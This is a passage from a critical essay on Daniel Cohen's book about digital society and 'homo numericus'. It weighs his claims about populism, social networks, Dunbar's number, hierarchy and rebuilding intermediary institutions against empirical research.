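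Atana reports that Cohen describes growing despair among workers, caught between a disappearing world and a digital one that rejects them. He is probably drawing on the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who documented rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among Americans without a degree. Those deaths began to climb in the 1990s, before social networks, and opioids account for many of them. In France the suicide rate has fallen since the mid-1980s, roughly when Cohen says the factory began to break up. The national rate could hide a worse trend among workers, but Cohen would need to provide evidence of one.

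The political half of the argument has better support. Cohen finds the clearest sign of broken ties in the language of politics, where people used to talk about workers, the bourgeoisie and redistribution, and now talk about racial or national identities. Populism feeds on this, he told Paquot, because people without a class look for stories that explain their place in society. (Here the taste for stories from his first chapter finally has some work to do.)

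Cohen had studied these voters himself in *Les Origines du populisme* (2019), written with Yann Algan, Elizabeth Beasley and Martial Foucault. They used surveys of French voters to separate satisfaction with one's life from trust in other people. Voters for the radical left and the radical right were both dissatisfied, but only those on the left tended to trust others. Income and class alone would not have predicted that split. The study links the distrust to the isolation of people in service jobs, who often work without stable colleagues.

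This fits Cohen's account well, with two reservations. A survey can't establish whether isolation makes people distrustful or distrustful people become isolated. Also, almost nothing in the explanation depends on computers, so it would apply equally to a country with outsourcing and weak unions but no internet.

### How new is digital man?

Cohen accepts that last point. He writes, in Agence Europe's translation, that technologies strengthen a society's existing tendencies and exaggerate people's latent impulses, but "do not invent them".

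The limit is meant to keep Cohen clear of technological determinism, the view that technology alone settles how a society develops, but it only partly succeeds. Technology that amplifies only some tendencies can still change the result. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, other users had written the hostile posts, and moving them up or down was enough to change how people felt about their opponents. So Cohen's sentence is true, but it leaves a lot of responsibility with whoever sets the ranking. A ranking rule also provides the mechanism missing from his line about Dylan and Thatcher.

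Cohen doesn't always keep to this limit himself. He told Paquot that we are "totally different" beings and that a deep reconfiguration of social life "seems written". But people can't be totally different if technology only exaggerates what was already there, and little about that reconfiguration is predetermined if companies choose what to exaggerate.

The evidence favours Cohen's more cautious claim. A shift of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is worth having in an election year, but it doesn't amount to a new kind of person. However, the experiments were short, and their subjects were adults who had already used social media for years. They can't measure the effects of growing up with it, which is how a new type would have to form. That leaves a more modest claim, that companies now provoke familiar human traits more often and fewer colleagues and institutions restrain those traits.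 Homo numericus is then a type in the same sense as the suburban commuter, an ordinary person whose circumstances shape how they behave.

Atana objects that Cohen uses concepts without examining them, making them measurable, or placing them in a period or a theory. This criticism applies most strongly to homo numericus, because a figure made of opposites is very hard to refute. The description fits lonely people and people with a thousand online friends, careful planners and impulsive shoppers. Boullier makes a related complaint about Bronner's work on online belief, which he says reduces everything to cognitive bias. That complaint applies less to Cohen, who also considers employers and unions, but the psychology in his first chapter could explain nearly any behaviour online.

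Still, Cohen knew a better way to test such claims. The 2019 study turned two vague feelings into survey questions and found a difference between voters that it might otherwise have missed. Researchers could do the same for homo numericus. They could test whether the people who most want control over their lives also most regret their time online, and whether that combination is more common among those who had a phone at twelve than among those who got one at forty.

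## The four societies and the coming "civilisation"

Cohen thinks homo numericus could still end up in a decent society. He makes the case in his fifth chapter, "L'imaginaire social" (roughly "the social imagination"), where he sorts societies by two distinctions. A society may be horizontal or vertical, and its members may picture the world in religious or in secular terms. Atana lists the four results:

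| | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian (horizontal)** | Hunter-gatherers | Digital society |
| **Hierarchical (vertical)** | Agrarian societies | Industrial society |

In Cohen's history, each new society differs from the previous one in either hierarchy or religion, but not both. Farming societies added a hierarchy to the religion people already had. Industrial society kept the hierarchy but dropped the religion, and digital society would drop the hierarchy too. That would bring people closer to hunter-gatherers, Cohen writes in the passage that Agence Europe quotes, "but without their superstitions, if possible".

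Equality and secularism have each existed before, so when Cohen says the fourth society has no precedent, he means the combination of the two. He made the same claim to Paquot, and compared the shock to the industrial revolutions of the nineteenth century. Those revolutions changed human relations as a side effect, whereas digital technology is meant to change them.

Cohen still needs reasons to expect that a society will fill the empty box in the table, and Atana reports three. People have come to treat self-expression as a basic value, the welfare state has made parents and children less dependent on each other for money, and education has weakened old forms of domination, above all that of men over women. These are good reasons to expect a more equal society, but none of them depends on digital technology. Digital technology mainly adds the ability for anyone to speak in public, and Cohen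 says it also creates new inequalities.

### "Civilisation" in quotation marks

Cohen doesn't explain the quotation marks in his subtitle in any available source, so any reading of them is an interpretation. The simplest is irony, which would fit the publisher's "so-called". But Albin Michel's sheet for the paperback also calls the dream behind the digital revolution a utopia and says the book aims to find a way to achieve it, which fits poorly with a purely ironic reading.

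Rotillon would attribute the quotation marks around "civilisation" to habit. He notes that Cohen's earlier titles have a word in brackets, as in an "(anxious)" introduction to economics and a "(feverish)" chronicle. He thinks, unkindly but plausibly, that the brackets let an expert keep his distance from his own subject.

A third reading fits the argument best. Cohen may be withholding the word until the new society has institutions to go with its technology. According to Baudelot, the 2018 book proposed days without computers or phones to "recivilise" relations between people. This suggests that civilisation meant to Cohen a way of treating others rather than a level of technical progress. The French jurist Alain Supiot makes a similar point in *Civilisation numérique*, a report by the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory council, that uses the word without quotation marks. He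 thinks the digital revolution is at least as large as the second industrial revolution, and that the problem is knowing which new institutions can accompany it.

### Four hard cases

Baudelot objected to the earlier book that societies are far from horizontal when a few companies such as Google and Amazon dominate economic life and learn every detail of people's lives. In *L'urgence d'exploiter les technologies émergentes*, an interview with the data scientist Jim Guszcza, Naudet (2022) likewise warns of a digital panopticon owned by a few firms that are not accountable to voters.

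Cohen could reply that his distinction concerns how people deal with each other. Two users of a network may be equals even if neither has any say over the company. But the equality between users is doubtful too. Bonnamy explains in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society* that the two sociologists argue that constant measurement and ranking now organise economic and social life. A driver with a rating of 4.6 stars has a rank, just as a foreman did, though the foreman at least knew who had given him his rank and could complain to that person.

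Cohen himself describes an "impoverishing growth" that enriches those at the top without limit while the middle and working classes decline. So although the fourth box describes what the founders of digital society hoped for, it's more accurate to call that society horizontal in its manners but vertical in its distribution of power and money.

Religious industrial countries are a problem for the third box, which classes industrial society as secular. Gallup found in 1947, near the height of American industry, that 76 percent of adults in the United States belonged to a church or other congregation. Cohen's own conclusion raises a similar difficulty. In a sentence that Jordan quotes, he writes that the days when "the Church or the Communist Party" could unite the faith of much of society will never return, and those were the days of industrial society. He can answer that religion no longer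 justified the hierarchy at work, since a foreman's authority rested on output rather than God. That defence works, but "secular" then describes how a society justifies its ranks rather than what its members believe.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart handled such cases better. Using the World Values Survey, he placed countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to self-expression. Industrialisation mostly moves a country towards secular values, and the shift to services towards self-expression. Cohen's scheme is similar enough that Inglehart's is a likely source for it. But Inglehart's two scales can describe the United States as expressive and still fairly religious, and Russia as secular without being expressive, while neither combination fits Cohen's categories.

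Religion has also persisted in the digital world. Agence Europe's reviewer remarks that superstitions have proved resilient. The Pew Research Center found that the Christian share of American adults fell from 78 percent in 2007 to 62 percent in 2023–24, but that the decline had levelled off since about 2019. This isn't evidence of a revival, and Cohen may mean something weaker by "secular" than a decline in religion. His section title, "The Secular Age", recalls the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom a secular age is one in which belief is one option among several. Someone who converts after watching sermons on YouTube has chosen a faith in this way. Still, Cohen himself says that people go online to find beliefs that suit them, which makes "without their superstitions" the least likely part of his hope.

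The first category, egalitarian hunter-gatherers, also has exceptions. The Tlingit and the Haida, on the north-west coast of North America, lived by fishing, hunting and gathering, yet had nobles, commoners and slaves. The usual explanation is that dried salmon keeps, so some families could control the store. The idea that foragers were equal also comes partly from European philosophy, as La Vie des idées (2021) recounts. Hobbes saw anarchy in early reports from the Americas, Rousseau idealised the people they described, and Adam Smith was the first to class such societies as hunter-gatherers.

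In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further. They deny that small, poor bands living on land no farmer wants can represent ancient foragers in general. They also argue that people have lived in large, complex societies without hierarchy before and so could do it again, according to Raven Magazine's *An Archeology for a Better Future*. Other scholars dispute much of their evidence. If they are right, Cohen's idea of a horizontal society is less novel but, more importantly, easier to defend against the usual objection that hierarchy is unavoidable among millions of people.

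### A hundred and fifty friends

The table leaves out the size of each society. In a band of hunter-gatherers everyone knows everyone, and this can be the basis for equality. Atana says Cohen begins from the contrast between small groups and large anonymous ones, which lack ties of affection and solidarity. The chapter's opening section is called "The law of 150 friends".

The number comes from the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar. He compared the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with the size of social groups in monkeys and apes, and extended the trend to humans, which gave a group size of 148. In an interview with Social Science Bites (2013), he described these 150 or so people as those one might send a Christmas card to, or make an effort to contact at least once a year. Friendships decay quickly when people don't meet, and Facebook seems only to slow the decay.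 The limit is partly one of brainpower, as Dunbar puts it in *Social cognition on the Internet*, and partly one of time. A network can store 5,000 names, but its users have no more time for friends, so time limits friendship as it limits the work of Cohen's doctor.

Dunbar tested this in a 2016 survey of British adults. They had an average of 155 Facebook friends in one sample and 183 in another, but thought they could turn to only about four of them in a crisis.

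The evidence for the exact number is much weaker than its fame suggests. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the calculation in *Biology Letters* (2021) with newer data and statistical methods. Their best estimates ranged from 16 to 109 depending on the method, and the margins of error ran from 2 to 520. They concluded that naming any one number is futile. Dunbar rejects their methods and points to the many human groups with roughly 150 members, from villages to army companies.

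Cohen's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even someone who could keep up 520 relationships would know less than one percent of a town of 60,000. People deal with the rest through institutions. A patient lets an unknown surgeon operate because a medical school and a hospital have vouched for the surgeon, and being able to send the surgeon a message adds very little to that trust. The fantasy of a society that only communicates leaves out this role of institutions. Cohen writes that institutions, whether churches, parties, sects or businesses, let people rise above the few networks they would form by themselves.

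Those few networks also tend to contain people who are alike, and a larger choice makes this worse. Suppose one adult in ten shares someone's unusual opinion. In a village of 150 adults, about 15 agree with it, and everyone has to get along with people who don't. Among a million people online, 100,000 agree, which is more than enough to fill a circle of 150, even without an algorithm. Angela Bahns, Kate Pickett and Christian Crandall found the same effect offline in 2012, when they compared pairs of friends at a large American university and at small colleges nearby. The friends at the large university were more alike in their attitudes, although its students were more diverse.

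Cohen calls this section "The triumph of endogamy", after the practice of marrying within one's own group. In remarks reported by Agenda Culturel, he calls ties within one's own group "pathological", because a person grows by confronting others. Factories and public schools made people do this almost by accident, since their members hadn't chosen one another. But the American earnings records show that firms have themselves become places where similar people work together, and an institution can do what Cohen wants only if it brings different people together.

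### Winter is coming

In his next two chapters, Cohen asks whether such a society could deal with a serious danger. He first considers the pandemic, which he treats as a test of social, political and educational ties. According to Atana, the pandemic also made digital society more tempting, because lockdown showed that people could work and study from home. ProMarket suggests that the pandemic only sped up a shift already under way.

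The pandemic is mixed evidence that people see dangers and fail to act together. Rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses, but scientists, companies and regulators had produced those vaccines within a year. This supports Cohen's case for institutions more than it counts against human foresight.

Climate change fits Cohen's argument better, since the warnings have been clear for decades. He says people fail to act because rivalry distracts them from the danger and immediate problems crowd out the long term. Most economists would first point out that a country producing one percent of the world's emissions pays the full cost of cutting its own, while most of the benefit goes to others, so even a far-sighted country has a reason to wait. Better awareness alone would not remove that reason, though enforceable agreements could. Cohen comes close to this when he tells Paquot that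 denouncing politicians online mobilises people, but only organised social actors can produce a solution.

The last full chapter, "In a hundred years", takes up the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century living standards in rich countries would rise between four and eight times and people would work about 15 hours a week. Cohen says that consumption per person has quadrupled since before the 1960s, but the short week has not arrived. He argues that this is because capitalism stimulates people's appetites, so that goods nobody had heard of a few years earlier become indispensable. Kireyev reports that Cohen's posthumous book compares the economic problem to a walker who never reaches the horizon. If Cohen is right, growth will never make people content enough to give some of it up for the climate.

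### Rebuilding what stands in between

Cohen wants to rebuild the intermediary institutions, and he told Paquot that the aim is a society both horizontal and inclusive. He doesn't want to restore the old ones, and Jordan quotes him saying "we need to be more modest". His list includes universities, hospitals, "post-industrial unions" and a press that has overcome fake news. He thinks firms matter because people share their lives there, and that democracy still needs parties.

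Cohen's model is academic life, where hierarchy is weak and people have a right to be heard and a duty to answer questions. The model is attractive, since a doctoral student can refute a famous economist, though it is also flattering to Cohen's own profession. But seminars can work with weak hierarchy because universities select their members strictly beforehand, which a trade union or a town can't do, and because those members broadly agree on what counts as a good argument. The École normale supérieure, where Cohen taught, admits most of its French students through one of the hardest examinations in the country.

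Jordan's main objection is that Cohen leaves the means of restoring respect for institutions largely unexplained. This is true of most of Cohen's list, but less so of his demand that social welfare law cover the gig economy, which governments know how to do. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive under which a platform worker counts as an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss the worker. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Such a law gives a courier an employer to bargain with, which could be the start of a post-industrial union, but it doesn't give the courier daily contact with colleagues.

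Cohen's most specific proposal is for regulators to monitor news providers on several criteria and rank them, so that readers could learn whom to trust. Jordan replies that the criteria would be contentious and would probably reflect the outlook of a particular group. Similar ratings have already proved contentious. NewsGuard, an American company, has scored news sites for reliability since 2018, and in 2024 Republicans in Congress opened an investigation of it.

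The second half is less certain. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Both Democrats and Republicans trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake ones, and ratings that weighted the parties equally had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. A regulator could therefore have a politically balanced panel of citizens rate news sites, which would suit a horizontal society better than a committee of experts.

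Fair ratings might still change very little. In 2022 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported an experiment in which some Americans had NewsGuard's labels added to their search results and social feeds. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much people read unreliable sites, and the labels did not make people less likely to believe popular falsehoods about Covid. The heaviest readers of misinformation, whom one would most like to reach, showed signs of improvement, but this is a long way from restoring trust in the press.

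Jordan also points out that institutions themselves stoke division, censor people and destroy trust. Cohen's account of unions partly answers this. In Agenda Culturel's summary, unions mediate and organise democratic confrontation. On this view, an institution doesn't have to prevent conflict. A strike divides a company bitterly, but unlike a quarrel between strangers on X, it has a demand, two sides that can negotiate and usually a date when people go back to work. The answer fails when an institution gains more from continuing a fight than from settling it, as a political party may if anger brings in votes and donations. Cohen says institutions should be inclusive and reduce social disparities, which would rule out such a party in principle, but he doesn't say who would apply this test.
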